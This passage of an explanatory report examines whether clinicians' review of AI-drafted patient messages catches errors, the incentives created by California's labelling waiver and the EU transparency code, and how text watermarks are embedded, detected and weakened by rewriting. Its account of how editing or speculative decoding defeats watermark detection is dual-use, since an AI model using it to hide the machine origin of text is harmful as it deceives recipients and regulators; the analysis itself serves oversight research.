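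Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, examined 1,570 drafts from Stanford, of which clinicians had used only 132. A language model judging the drafts counted 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded draft, so clinicians were apparently good at avoiding the worst ones. The used drafts were less likely than the discarded ones to address the patient by the wrong name or answer only part of the question, but slightly more likely to fail to direct a patient to urgent care or to say when to seek help.

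This evidence is suggestive at best. The judge found only 36 errors in the used drafts, so the small increases rest on a few cases. Its detailed labels matched a physician's on only half of the 100 messages the physician checked. Biro's simulation also doesn't show that omissions are much harder to catch than false statements. Five physicians flagged the reply about the child, and no more than seven corrected any of the other errors, including the drug name, which was visible on the screen.

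### Reviewers who reject and rewrite

Clinicians in early pilots sent few AI drafts unchanged, which suggests they weren't simply approving whatever the AI wrote. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists pilots in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In one of them, clinicians sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. In another, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying, and examples showed them keeping the AI's pleasantries while rewriting the substance. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and also reports low use in real clinics and a near-universal need for edits.

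These figures are partly reassuring. A clinician who ignores a draft does not pass on its errors, but does not review it either. Low use is therefore better evidence of how useful early drafts were than of how carefully clinicians read the ones they kept.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) measured both use of AI drafts and time spent at the University Medical Center Groningen, in the Netherlands. It followed 100 clinicians who sent 919 replies over 16 weeks in 2024. The software did not let them send a draft immediately. They had to start from either the draft or a blank page, and they chose the draft for 58% of replies. In more than half of those, less than a tenth of the wording matched the draft, so about a quarter of all replies kept a meaningful amount of the AI's text.

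One exchange illustrates a good edit. A patient who had had norovirus, a stomach infection, asked when to send in a stool sample. The draft advised waiting until three weeks after the symptoms, when the virus should have gone. The clinician noticed that the sample was for a calprotectin test, advised waiting four weeks, and explained what they might do if the value was high. The draft looked complete, and the clinician could improve it only by knowing what the sample was for.

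Clinicians who kept a substantial part of the draft took a median of 153 seconds per reply, compared with 157 for those who started from a blank page, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They spent less time writing (74 seconds instead of 88) but more time between opening the message and starting the reply (53 seconds instead of 34). The extra 19 seconds suggest that they were reading the draft, although reading and answering a colleague's question look the same in an audit log. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues interpret the wide variation in editing as a sign of safe use. Their data don't establish this, because they counted words and seconds, not errors in the messages patients received.

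### When editing takes as long as writing

Careful editing may cancel out the time a draft saves. Physicians "may spend more time editing responses than it would take to write them", according to *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a July 2026 news release from Dartmouth. The release describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinicians.

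Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, collected conversations in which clinicians had written the replies themselves, and used nearly all of them to train models. Various models then drafted replies to several hundred test messages. A separate model estimated how much a clinician would have to add and delete to turn each draft into the reply a clinician had actually written. The best drafts reduced this estimated editing by 25% to 26%. The researchers did not time any clinicians and left that to future work.

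The researchers also used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, which reduced editing by only 24%, about as much as drafts from the best models did. Two competent doctors may answer the same patient differently, so a small reduction does not mean that a draft is wrong.

Still, some of the differences mattered. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special training or prompting did so in 2%. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI suggested she might need to adjust her diet, but the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

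Reducing the editing by a quarter leaves about 75% of it to do. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, told Dartmouth that rewriting 75% of a draft may take longer than starting from scratch. He guessed that the share would have to fall below 30% before drafts helped substantially. For short messages, though, physicians he works with say drafts save about a quarter of their time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a smaller saving of about 20 seconds per reply at New York University, which reviewing and editing might offset.

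The Indian eye surgeons saved time almost entirely on the drafts they didn't edit. Editing a draft took them 50 seconds on average, compared with 52 seconds for writing an answer from scratch. But they edited only 34 of the 144 drafts, and the overall average of 28 seconds implies that they spent about 21 seconds on each of the others.

### What better models change

Most of these studies tested GPT-4 or models of similar age. In 2024, Mass General Brigham, a health system in Boston, reported that 58% of GPT-4's drafts were acceptable without editing and that 7% were unsafe if left unedited. Those percentages are out of date. Current models presumably make fewer serious errors, although the studies that directly compare models on patient messages are still small. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), which covers 51 messages about cancer treatment,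 clinicians preferred drafts from two systems that the institution managed itself to those from Epic, a large medical records software supplier. The gains were largest in completeness and empathy, and smaller in correctness. More complete drafts would help with omissions in particular, but the clinicians still had occasional concerns about the medical recommendations.

Fewer errors may also make reviewers less alert to those that remain. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people who label data for AI systems missed targets more often when the targets were rarer. In one experiment, when 10% of the items were targets, the average person missed more than half of them, and pooling more people's judgments made the result worse. A clinic that adds a second reviewer may gain little if both reviewers are used to drafts with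 few errors.

Even an ideally rational reviewer would check a better model's drafts less. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search with diminishing returns. The reviewer stops when another minute of checking would cost more time than it can be expected to save later. That point comes when the chance that a draft still contains an undetected error has fallen to

*q*<sup>†</sup> = *κ* / (*c* − *R*)

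where *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, *R* is the time needed to fix it, and *c* is the time lost if it gets through. In Lijo's example these are 5, 10 and 600 minutes, so *q*<sup>†</sup> is about 0.85%. If 5% of the drafts contain an error, the formula implies about nine minutes of checking per draft. If 1% do, it implies less than one minute. In both cases about 0.85% of the drafts go out with an error. The better model saves time but lets through just as many errors, until it is so accurate that checking no longer pays.

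Real reviewers do not know how often the drafting model makes errors and may trust it too much. Lijo tested this with AI reviewers checking figures in business briefs. When he told them that the drafting model made errors a tenth as often as it did, they checked seven fewer of the nine figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs instead of none. Human reviewers may behave differently, but the physicians in Biro's study also showed high trust and missed many errors.

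### A thousand drafts

A simple calculation puts the error rate and the quality of review together. If reviewers handle *N* drafts, a share *e* of which contain a serious error, and catch a share *d* of those errors, the number that reach recipients is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *d*)

The figures below are illustrative, not estimates for any hospital.

| Drafts | Drafts with a serious error | Share caught | Errors that reach recipients |
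|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 60% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 30% | 35 |
| 1,000 | 25 (2.5%) | 30% | 17.5 |
| 3,000 | 75 (2.5%) | 60% | 30 |

Reviewers who catch 30% of errors let through 15 more errors per thousand drafts than reviewers who catch 60%. The physicians in Biro's study caught close to 30%, so 60% would be a marked improvement.

A better model can reduce the number of errors that reach recipients even if reviewers become much less vigilant. If the model makes half as many errors and reviewers catch 30% of them instead of 60%, slightly fewer errors get through than before. When the error rate halves, more errors get through only if reviewers become more than twice as likely to miss each one. Reviewers who miss 40% of errors would have to start missing more than 80%, and for reviewers who already miss 70%, such an increase is impossible.

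A rise in the number of messages is harder to offset. If easier drafting triples it, 30 errors get through even with the better model and the more careful reviewers, compared with 20 at the start. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes the same point about an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the applications and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

The calculation assumes that all errors are equally easy to catch and that reviewers never introduce new ones. It also leaves out the errors doctors would make without AI. If the same doctors made 30 errors per thousand when writing unaided, 20 would be an improvement.

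### What an unedited draft proves

A doctor who sends 90% of drafts unedited may still be reviewing them carefully, though a manager might suspect token review. In 2024, more than half of Mass General Brigham's drafts already needed no changes. As drafts improve, doctors will edit a smaller share of them even if they read every word as carefully as before.

The eye surgeons left 110 of their 144 drafts unedited, but their comments to Sharma and colleagues suggest that they had read at least some of them. One recalled a draft that told patients they could wash their hair a week after surgery. He would have said two weeks, but he left it because it was "not completely wrong". Sharma and colleagues count his deference to the draft as automation bias. His review was more than token, but he still submitted advice that he would not have given himself, and the unedited draft did not show that he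 had noticed the difference.

Timing can rule out some claims of review, since nobody reads a 300-word letter in two seconds. The surgeons spent 21 seconds on an average unedited draft, which was enough to read its 60 or so words but not to look much up. A longer interval proves little, since the doctor may have been away from the desk. Dissanayake and colleagues likewise warn against treating activity as proof of review, because a person can click, scroll and approve without evaluating anything, or read closely while sitting still. To measure how many errors reviewers catch, someone has to know beforehand which drafts contain them, as Biro and colleagues did.

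## Whether the exemption rewards token review

Under California's waiver, a doctor who checks an AI draft and a colleague who only glances at one may both leave off the AI label, and the records seldom show which of them did the work. This suggests an argument against review-based exemptions:

1. A label costs the sender goodwill.
2. A careful review costs the sender time.
3. Outsiders cannot see how careful a review was.
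4. So a sender who can escape the label by approving a draft will approve it cheaply.

Experiments support the premise that labelling a message as AI-drafted loses the sender goodwill, although patients marked down a doctor's labelled reply only slightly. Senders also expect labels to hurt them. In its position paper *Transparency of media content generated by AI* (2025), VAUNET, which represents Germany's commercial broadcasters, warns that excessive labelling could cast doubt on the trustworthiness and value of editorial content. The broadcasters were lobbying and may have exaggerated, but senders who expect a label to hurt them have a motive to avoid it even if they are wrong.

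Review also seems to take time, since the clinicians in Groningen who kept much of an AI draft spent about as long on each reply as those who wrote from scratch. Patients cannot see the review, and a regulator with access to the audit log could catch only implausibly fast approvals.

The conclusion is conjecture. It assumes that senders weigh only these factors, but many doctors would read a draft carefully because a patient is going to act on it. The physicians in Biro's simulation missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts even though they had no label to avoid. This shows that review can fail without a bad incentive, but not whether an exemption makes it worse. Clinicians in the early hospital pilots discarded most of their drafts, which suggests they were not trying to approve them with as little effort as possible.

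California's law doesn't require clinics to record their reviews, so its effect on how carefully doctors read is hard to measure. It is also unclear whether any regulator has penalised a clinic under it. Even a penalty for a missing disclaimer would reveal little about token review unless the regulator had looked into how the doctor read the message. A hospital could run a better test by randomly assigning doctors to two groups, one where approving a draft removes the label and one where the label stays on. If the doctors who could remove the label read faster and caught fewer errors, that would be some evidence that the exemption rewards token review.

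### What a glance saves

A cost model with invented figures shows how the incentive works. In the model, a doctor's time costs the clinic $4 a minute, a glance takes five seconds and a careful review takes a minute. A label costs $2 in lost goodwill. Errors in an unreviewed draft cost the clinic an average of $1 in claims and complaints. Careful review cuts that to 20 cents, and a glance doesn't reduce it.

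| What the clinic does | Lost goodwill | Time | Expected liability | Total per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels the message without review | $2.00 | – | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| Token review, no label | – | $0.33 | $1.00 | $1.33 |
| Substantive review, no label | – | $4.00 | $0.20 | $4.20 |

Token review is by far the cheapest option. It is cheaper than labelling whenever a label costs more than the 33 cents of time spent glancing at the draft, which would be true even if recipients barely minded AI. Substantive review is cheaper than token review only if it reduces expected liability by more than the $3.67 of extra time it takes, and here the reduction is 80 cents.

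Whether the waiver makes things worse depends on the alternative. If no law required a label, the clinic could send the draft unread and unlabelled for $1.00, which is even cheaper than token review. Compared with having no law, California's act gives the clinic a reason to have someone look at the message. Under the waiver, the clinic saves $1.67 by having someone read the message for five seconds instead of labelling it, but saves nothing more if they read for the other 55.

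Those 55 seconds may be worth a lot to the patient. Suppose errors in unreviewed drafts do an average of $6 of harm per message, and careful review reduces this to $1.20. Counting both the doctor's time and the patient's harm, a glance costs $6.33 and a careful review costs $5.20. But the clinic pays for the time, while the patient bears most of the harm without compensation.

An expected penalty of more than $1.67 per message for token review would make it more expensive than labelling. The clinic would then switch to labelling, at $3.00 per message, because substantive review costs $4.20. Substantive review becomes the cheapest lawful choice only if the label costs more than $3.20 in goodwill or the review takes less than $2.80 of the doctor's time.

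Even then, the penalty has to be large enough. If the label cost $3.50, the clinic would prefer substantive review to labelling, but it would still choose token review unless the expected penalty exceeded $2.87. Making substantive review cheaper helps more. If the software put the laboratory values next to the sentences that mention them and cut the cost of careful reading to $2.50, the total cost of substantive review would fall to $2.70, and an expected penalty of just over $1.37 would be enough.

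A switch to labelling is not a bad result for the patient, who would at least learn that AI wrote the message and that nobody vouches for it. But lawmakers who offered the waiver to encourage careful review would still not get it.

### Europe's vanishing review record

A penalty for sham review is credible only if someone can prove that the review was a sham. The European Union's exemption covers published text, not private correspondence, but the argument over how to document it is relevant to messages too. A voluntary code of practice sets out how organisations can show that they comply with Article 50 of the AI Act. Six independent experts chaired the drafting, and hundreds of participants commented.

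In *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (December 2025), Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues asked organisations that relied on the exemption to keep "minimal documentation". It had to name the person with editorial responsibility, describe the measures and staff that ensured adequate review, give the date of the review and approval, and include a reference to the final approved version, such as a file name or web address.

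The *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which the same group issued in March, dropped the date and the reference but still called for documentation "demonstrating" that texts had undergone review. Under the final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, most signatories need a review policy instead. The policy must identify who is responsible and outline the measures and staff, but this "does not entail having to document individual instances of human review". Media companies already subject to editorial standards can apply their existing procedures.

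The chairs wrote in March that any elements going beyond the act's obligations were now voluntary. They did not say whether these included the date and the version reference, but it seems likely, since the act requires a review and does not mention a record of it. CEPIC's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026), a notice from a trade body for picture agencies, reports that the European Commission wanted the new draft to give signatories more flexibility and a lighter compliance burden.

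Media organisations had pressed for both. VAUNET argued that broadcasters facing rising costs needed the efficiency AI offers, and that a text under editorial control needs no label. The European Magazine Media Association (EMMA) wanted editorial teams to be free to use AI if a human properly reviews the final product and someone holds legal or editorial responsibility for it. The EBU (2026), an alliance of public broadcasters, asked the Commission in a joint letter to bear in mind that the media already work under strict editorial standards. These groups wrote mostly about labels, not the two deleted entries, so their submissions explain the direction of the change better than its details.

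Press freedom is a more serious objection than cost. An official who can demand to see who approved which version of an article, and when, may learn how a newsroom handled a sensitive story. Under the final code, the commitment on review must not affect media freedom, editorial independence or the protection of journalists' sources. That concern applies less to a company newsletter or a city's health bulletin, but the code does not require their publishers to keep individual records either.

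The case for the records is that a claim to have reviewed a text is very hard to test without them. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum* points out that media companies can declare to large online platforms that they exercise human review or editorial control, and that a company doing so is in effect claiming the AI Act's exemption. The firm asks what standard of review would be sufficient. The Commission's guidelines have since set a demanding one, but it is of limited use to a regulator who can't find out what review a particular text received.

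A date and a file name would have tied the approval to one fixed text, though they would not have shown that an editor thought about it. The link to a fixed text matters because the exemption lapses if AI makes substantive changes after a person has signed off. Without a reference to the approved version, a regulator may be unable to tell that the published text is different. Dates, especially with times attached, can also reveal an impossible pace, such as one editor approving 400 articles in an afternoon. Publishing software usually stores this information already, so the argument that recording it is too burdensome looks weak for all but the smallest organisations.

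The final code is in tension with the guidelines, under which an editorial policy alone does not count as review. The European Commission also says that once a code has been assessed as adequate, authorities will focus on whether signatories have adhered to it. Non-signatories may face more requests for information and should compare their own measures with the code's. A publisher could therefore sign, maintain a respectable policy and expect most questions to be about that policy. Skimming a text would still break the law, and signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, but the expected penalty in the cost model depends on what a regulator is likely to examine.

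Reader complaints are unlikely to fill the gap. The first draft committed signatories to letting outsiders report missing labels, but the final code only encourages them to do so. Signatories must look into reports made "in a substantiated manner", and a reader who suspects that an editor only skimmed an article has no way to substantiate that suspicion. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, concludes that much will depend on how national authorities interpret and assess compliance. Those authorities have had the power to do so only since August.

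### "Meaningful" human involvement in data protection law

The same problem arose earlier in European data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. A loan refusal is a typical example. A bank might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

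Europe's data protection authorities anticipated token review in their 2018 guidelines on automated decision-making, which state that human oversight must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The authorities also tell organisations to record in their impact assessments how far humans are involved and at what stage.

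Courts have tested claims that a human was involved in a decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case about drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform over suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the drivers' cases, but the court was not convinced that their role had been much more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In both cases the judges asked how much difference the human had made, which is also the right question to ask about an approved draft.

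Part of this approach would work well for messages. The regulation requires organisations to show that they comply, so Uber's lack of good evidence about its reviewers counted against it. California's AB 3030 has no such rule. If it did, a clinic that omits the disclaimer would have to show that its doctors review drafts properly.

Token review is harder to detect in messages than in decisions about loans or jobs, however. Someone who has lost a loan or a job knows it and has a reason to ask how the decision was made. A patient who receives a fluent, friendly and wrong explanation of a blood test has no such reason to ask. How often people override the computer is also less informative for messages. If a bank's staff never depart from the computer's score in thousands of varied cases, they are probably not exercising judgment, but a doctor who rarely changes a good model's drafts may be reading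 every one of them.

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, doubts that requiring meaningful involvement can work at all. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and found that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require, because they tend to defer to the algorithm or override it at the wrong moments. It also found that the policies create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed software and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to the employee who was supposed to catch its mistakes.

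Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should justify using it and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and the public should be able to examine both. Green was writing about governments that predict or decide things about people, where it is often unclear what the right answer would have been. A doctor reviewing a draft is in a better position, since the doctor can check a value against the laboratory report and could have written the reply unaided. But the criticism about blame applies in full, because the waiver ensures that a licensed professional has officially "read and reviewed" a draft that harms a patient, even if the clinic gave that doctor 80 drafts to approve before lunch.

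### Licences, lawsuits and reputation

Defenders of the waiver can reply that doctors already have strong reasons to be careful. A careless doctor may lose a malpractice case, a licence or the trust of patients. These sanctions cover far more than AI-drafted messages.

The cost model includes expected liability, but this gives the clinic no reason to prefer the honest option of labelling an unreviewed draft over glancing at it and using the waiver to leave the label off. Liability is $1.00 per message either way. It does favour careful review over both. If careful review always removes 80% of the liability, the clinic will choose it once expected liability for an unreviewed draft reaches about $4.60 per message. Liability may well be that high for a message about a possible cancer. That is less plausible for a routine reply about mildly raised cholesterol, where an error may do no visible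 harm for years and the patient may never connect the harm with the message.

Conscience and professional pride are missing from the model. They probably explain much of the rewriting in the hospital pilots, and for some doctors they will outweigh all the figures in the table. They offer less protection when the draft is usually right and the inbox is full, because a doctor can skim without feeling careless. Other senders, such as a manager signing a condolence note or a company answering complaints, have no licensing board supervising them and may have no professional standards to fall back on.

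A better reply is that abolishing the waiver might leave patients with less review. If every AI-drafted message had to carry a label, the clinic in the model would pay $3.00 to label and send a message, $3.33 if a doctor also glanced at it, and $6.20 if the doctor reviewed it carefully, so it would send the message unreviewed. Some doctors would still review out of duty, but the law would no longer give the clinic a reason to pay for their time.

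How much patients would lose depends on how many errors a doctor catches at a glance. In the model, a glance catches nothing, which is too harsh. Even a hurried doctor would probably notice advice to swallow thirty Tylenol tablets, the example that worried California's legislators. The label may also prompt patients to check the facts, as it did the news readers in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* The disagreement is therefore about whether a glancing doctor or a forewarned patient would catch more serious errors. Patients have the advantage of knowing their own symptoms and medicines, but they are poorly placed to notice that a reply has left out a dangerous possibility. An experiment could settle this fairly cheaply by giving the same faulty replies to hurried doctors and to patients who have seen a label.

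### Five remedies

Lawmakers could require a label on every AI-drafted message, however carefully a person had reviewed it. Clinics could then no longer avoid the label by glancing at a draft, and regulators would not have to judge how carefully anyone had read it. But patients could not use the label to tell careful clinics from careless ones, and would tend to assume that both were careless.

Labels that describe the review avoid this problem. A message might say that AI drafted it and that Dr. Lee compared the results with the laboratory report. Suppose such a statement recovers $1.50 of the $2.00 in lost goodwill. An honest, careful clinic then pays $4.70 per message, while one that makes the statement after only a glance pays $1.83. Lying is still the cheapest option, but the clinic has now made a false statement in writing. An expected penalty of more than $1.17 would make that statement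 more expensive than a plain AI label, which costs $3.00.

The wording matters for enforcement because "reviewed by a doctor" is almost impossible to disprove, whereas a doctor who claims to have consulted the laboratory report should have left a record of opening it. The EU's code offers no such specific wording. Bontcheva and colleagues provide icons for AI-generated and AI-modified text, and report that explicit wording made the icons clearer in user tests in several member states. None of the icons indicates that a person has checked the text, and according to the code, its labels concern a text's origin, not its trustworthiness.

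Sampled audits would make sham reviews riskier. An auditor picks a few messages at random, reviews each one from scratch, and compares the result with what the doctor approved and which records the doctor opened. California's maximum penalty for a licensed facility, $25,000 per violation, is large enough that very few audits would be needed. If the state examined one message in 5,000 and could prove half of the shams it examined, the expected penalty would be $2.50 per message, well above the $1.67 at which the clinic gives up token review. If it could prove only one sham in a hundred, the expected penalty would be five cents. Defining "reviewed" and requiring records to be kept would make shams easier to prove, and would therefore deter them more than a bigger fine would. An audit should also look at many messages from the same clinic, because a pattern such as thirty approvals in three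 minutes is stronger evidence of a sham than one missed error, which even a careful doctor can make.

Planted test errors measure review more directly. Airport security already uses this method. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and supervisors see how many the screeners notice. A clinic could occasionally add a faulty draft to a doctor's queue, block it if the doctor approves it, and tell the doctor at once. The faults should include wrong values and missing sentences, such as the advice to get urgent help. Seeing errors regularly might also keep reviewers alert, since people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare.

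The results would be more useful for judging clinics than individuals. If a doctor catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. With 200 planted errors across a clinic and the same 60% caught, the range narrows to roughly 53% to 67%. Doctors may resent the tests, every planted draft takes some of their time, and a failure in the blocking software could send a deliberate error to a patient. Planted drafts that look artificial would also teach doctors to recognise tests instead of mistakes. Still, this is the only one of the five remedies that directly tests the assumption behind the waiver, that reviewers catch errors. It also suits Green's reversal of proof, because a legislature could reserve the exemption for clinics that had shown their reviewers catch a set share of planted errors.

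Workload limits deal with the employer's part in token review. The clinic decides how many drafts a doctor receives and how much time to allow for them, so penalties aimed at the doctor alone may punish someone who had no chance to read properly. Workload also matters for the legislator with 5,000 individual letters to constituents. At one minute each, an aide would need more than 83 hours to read them, so an office that approves them all in a day has not reviewed them, even if its policy requires review.

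Limits are fairly easy to check, and they avoid much of the press-freedom objection, because a regulator needs only the total number of approvals and the hours worked. Europe's final code may allow a crude version of this check, since it still asks most signatories to outline the staff they assign to review. If a website has two editors and publishes 900 AI-written articles a day, the editors have about one minute per article in an eight-hour shift, including fact-checking. Limits can cause delays, because a clinic that reaches its daily maximum must hire more reviewers, make patients wait, or send the remaining drafts unreviewed with a label. The clinic would also have to set different limits for different messages, as a cholesterol result takes less time to check than a biopsy report. Doctors may not use the time they are given, so a clinic that adopts a limit would still need audits or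 planted errors to find out whether the reviews had improved.

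## What watermarks and detectors can show about a message

Audits and planted errors can expose perfunctory review, but only to someone with access to the clinic's systems. A patient has only the message. Software can sometimes detect AI-generated text from the words alone, either by finding a watermark, which is a statistical pattern the AI system added while generating the text, or by finding features typical of AI prose.

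### How a watermark works

A language model produces text one token, meaning a word or a piece of a word, at a time. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and a random number determines which one is chosen. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could well be "overcast" or "grey" but is unlikely to be "sugary". A watermark uses choices like the one between "overcast" and "grey", which seldom matter to readers.

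In the "green list" method, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, it works like this:

1. The software combines a secret key with the last few tokens and uses the result to divide the vocabulary, seemingly at random, into favoured tokens and the rest.
2. It makes the favoured tokens slightly more probable, and the model picks the next token.
3. It divides the vocabulary again for the following token. The preceding words have changed, so the favoured tokens are different.
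4. Later, a detector that has the key recreates each division and counts the favoured tokens in the text.

Readers don't notice the watermark, because a word favoured in one sentence may not be favoured in the next. The detector needs the key and the text, but not the prompt or the model.

People who write without AI also use favoured tokens, but only by luck. The detector therefore has to work out whether a text contains more of them than luck would explain:

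*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

*T* is the number of tokens checked, *G* is the number of favoured ones among them, and *γ* (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary that the key marks as favoured at each step. Chance alone would produce about *γT* favoured tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance departure from that number, so *z* is the number of standard deviations by which *G* exceeds *γT*.

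Suppose the key favours half the vocabulary (*γ* = 0.5) and 65% of the tokens in a marked text are favoured. A 60-token email then has 39 favoured tokens, compared with the 30 expected by chance. The standard deviation is √15, or about 3.9, so *z* is about 2.3. A 200-token letter with the same share has a *z* of 4.2. If the sender replaces about half of the letter with their own words, which are favoured only half the time, the share falls to 57.5% and *z* to 2.1.

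| Message | Favoured tokens | *z* | Human-written messages per million that would score as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-token email | 39 (65%) | 2.3 | About 10,000 |
| 200-token letter | 130 (65%) | 4.2 | About 11 |
| The same letter after editing | 115 (57.5%) | 2.1 | About 17,000 |

The score grows with the square root of the length, so a text has to be four times as long to score twice as high. Adding unmarked text lowers the score. If a doctor keeps the 200-token draft unchanged but adds 200 tokens of their own, *z* for the whole message falls from 4.2 to 3.0.

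### False alarms in a large inbox

Whoever runs a detector has to choose the score at which it reports a watermark. An email company that checked ten million human-written messages and reported every one scoring above 2.3 would wrongly flag about 100,000. A threshold of 4 would reduce that to about 300, but a 60-token email would then need 46 favoured tokens, or 77%, and the detector would miss nearly all watermarked emails of that length. OpenAI raised the problem of false alarms at high volume in 2024 when it explained why it had not released an earlier watermark, according to The Decoder (2024).

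The reliability of a detector's flags also depends on how common marked messages are. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's current detector finds the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology when its target is to flag 1% of unmarked texts. Suppose the detector has the same error rates on a set of 100,000 letters. If 10,000 of them carry the mark, it correctly flags 8,000 and wrongly flags 900, so about nine in ten flags are correct. If only 1,000 carry the mark, it correctly flags 800 and wrongly flags 990, so more than half of the flags are wrong.

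### SynthID-Text

The green list makes some words more likely than they would otherwise be, which can slightly reduce the quality of the text. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and Google runs in its Gemini models, avoids this by changing only how the system makes its random choices. Anthropic compares the principle to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are as random to the players as before, but someone who knows pi can check the record afterwards and see where they came from.

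SynthID-Text chooses each token through a tournament. In the simplest version, the software draws two candidates according to the model's own probabilities, say "overcast" and "grey". It then uses the key and the preceding words to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin. The candidate with the higher score wins, and the software breaks ties at random. The full system uses more candidates and several rounds, with new scores in each round. Averaged over all possible keys, every word keeps the probability the model gave it.

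The two-candidate version also shows why predictable wording leaves little room for a mark. A word that a human chose has a score of 1 half the time. If the two candidates are different words, the winner has a score of 1 three-quarters of the time, because it misses only when both score 0. If both draws produce the same word, there is no contest, and the chance stays at one half. When *c* is the probability that both draws produce the same word, the expected share of words that score 1 is

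1/2 + (1 − *c*)/4

If *c* is 0.4, the share is 65%, as in the letter above. If the wording is so predictable that *c* is 0.9, the share is 52.5%, and a 200-token letter scores only 0.7, which could easily happen by chance. A letter that predictable would need about 7,200 tokens to score 4.2.

Sometimes a sentence leaves no choice about the next word. Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", after which only "Mathematica" is correct. A message about a blood test contains many words that can't be changed, including the name of the test, the value, the unit and the normal range. OpenAI found detection rates "substantially lower" for text with less freedom in its wording, such as mathematics. A condolence note allows far more freedom, but it is usually short.

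To test whether SynthID-Text affects quality, Google used it for some of Gemini's traffic. According to Anthropic, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference. Google's detector for developers returns "watermarked", "not watermarked" or "uncertain", and developers set the thresholds. The "uncertain" result is useful for letters, since many will be too short or too heavily edited for a definite result.

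Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal2*, compared several watermarks on 200-token answers from a small open model. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, they detected 89% of the answers marked with SynthID-Text, 89% of those marked with OpenAI's textGrain, and 91% of those marked with their own method.

When the researchers turned on speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one propose several tokens at a time, detection fell to 50% for SynthID-Text and 67% for textGrain. TextGrain reached 84% with OpenAI's own procedure, which gives up some of the speed, and the researchers' own method still reached 89%. The researchers work for Meta and ran the competing methods themselves, while OpenAI reports that textGrain did at least as well as the others in its own tests. Neither ranking is independent, but the large drops suggest that a watermark's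 performance depends on how the provider runs the model as well as on the text.

Rewriting also weakens a watermark. In OpenAI's tests, detection fell to 17% once a quarter of the words had changed. A doctor who thoroughly reworks a draft may therefore remove any detectable watermark, which would remain intact if the doctor approved the draft unread.

### Europe's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can read and to make it detectable as AI-generated. The rule covers private letters as well as published text. Unlike the labelling rule for publishers, it has no exemption for text that a human has reviewed. If a doctor uses AI to draft a message to a patient, the provider must mark the draft even if the doctor checks it carefully, though the patient will not see the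 mark.

Providers have to meet the act's requirements only as far as is technically feasible, which limits what they must do for text. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, found that no single method satisfies all of the requirements. A watermark that survives editing also survives malicious editing, so someone could reverse the advice in a marked letter and the detector would still link the letter to the AI provider. Digitally signed information about a file's origin is much harder to forge but easy to remove.

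In the June 2026 code of practice, Bontcheva and colleagues ask providers to watermark text, except for "very short text", currently anything under 200 tokens (roughly 150 words). They expect the threshold to fall as methods improve. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Bontcheva has said watermarking reduces quality only in very short texts and that the drafters discussed the threshold with major providers.

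The exception probably covers much ordinary correspondence. A three-sentence condolence note falls well below the threshold, as do answers like the Indian eye surgeons' unedited drafts, which averaged about 60 words. The tenant's agent could negotiate a whole lease in 80-word emails, none of which would need a watermark on its own. The agent would still have to tell the landlord that it is an AI, because that duty applies at any length.

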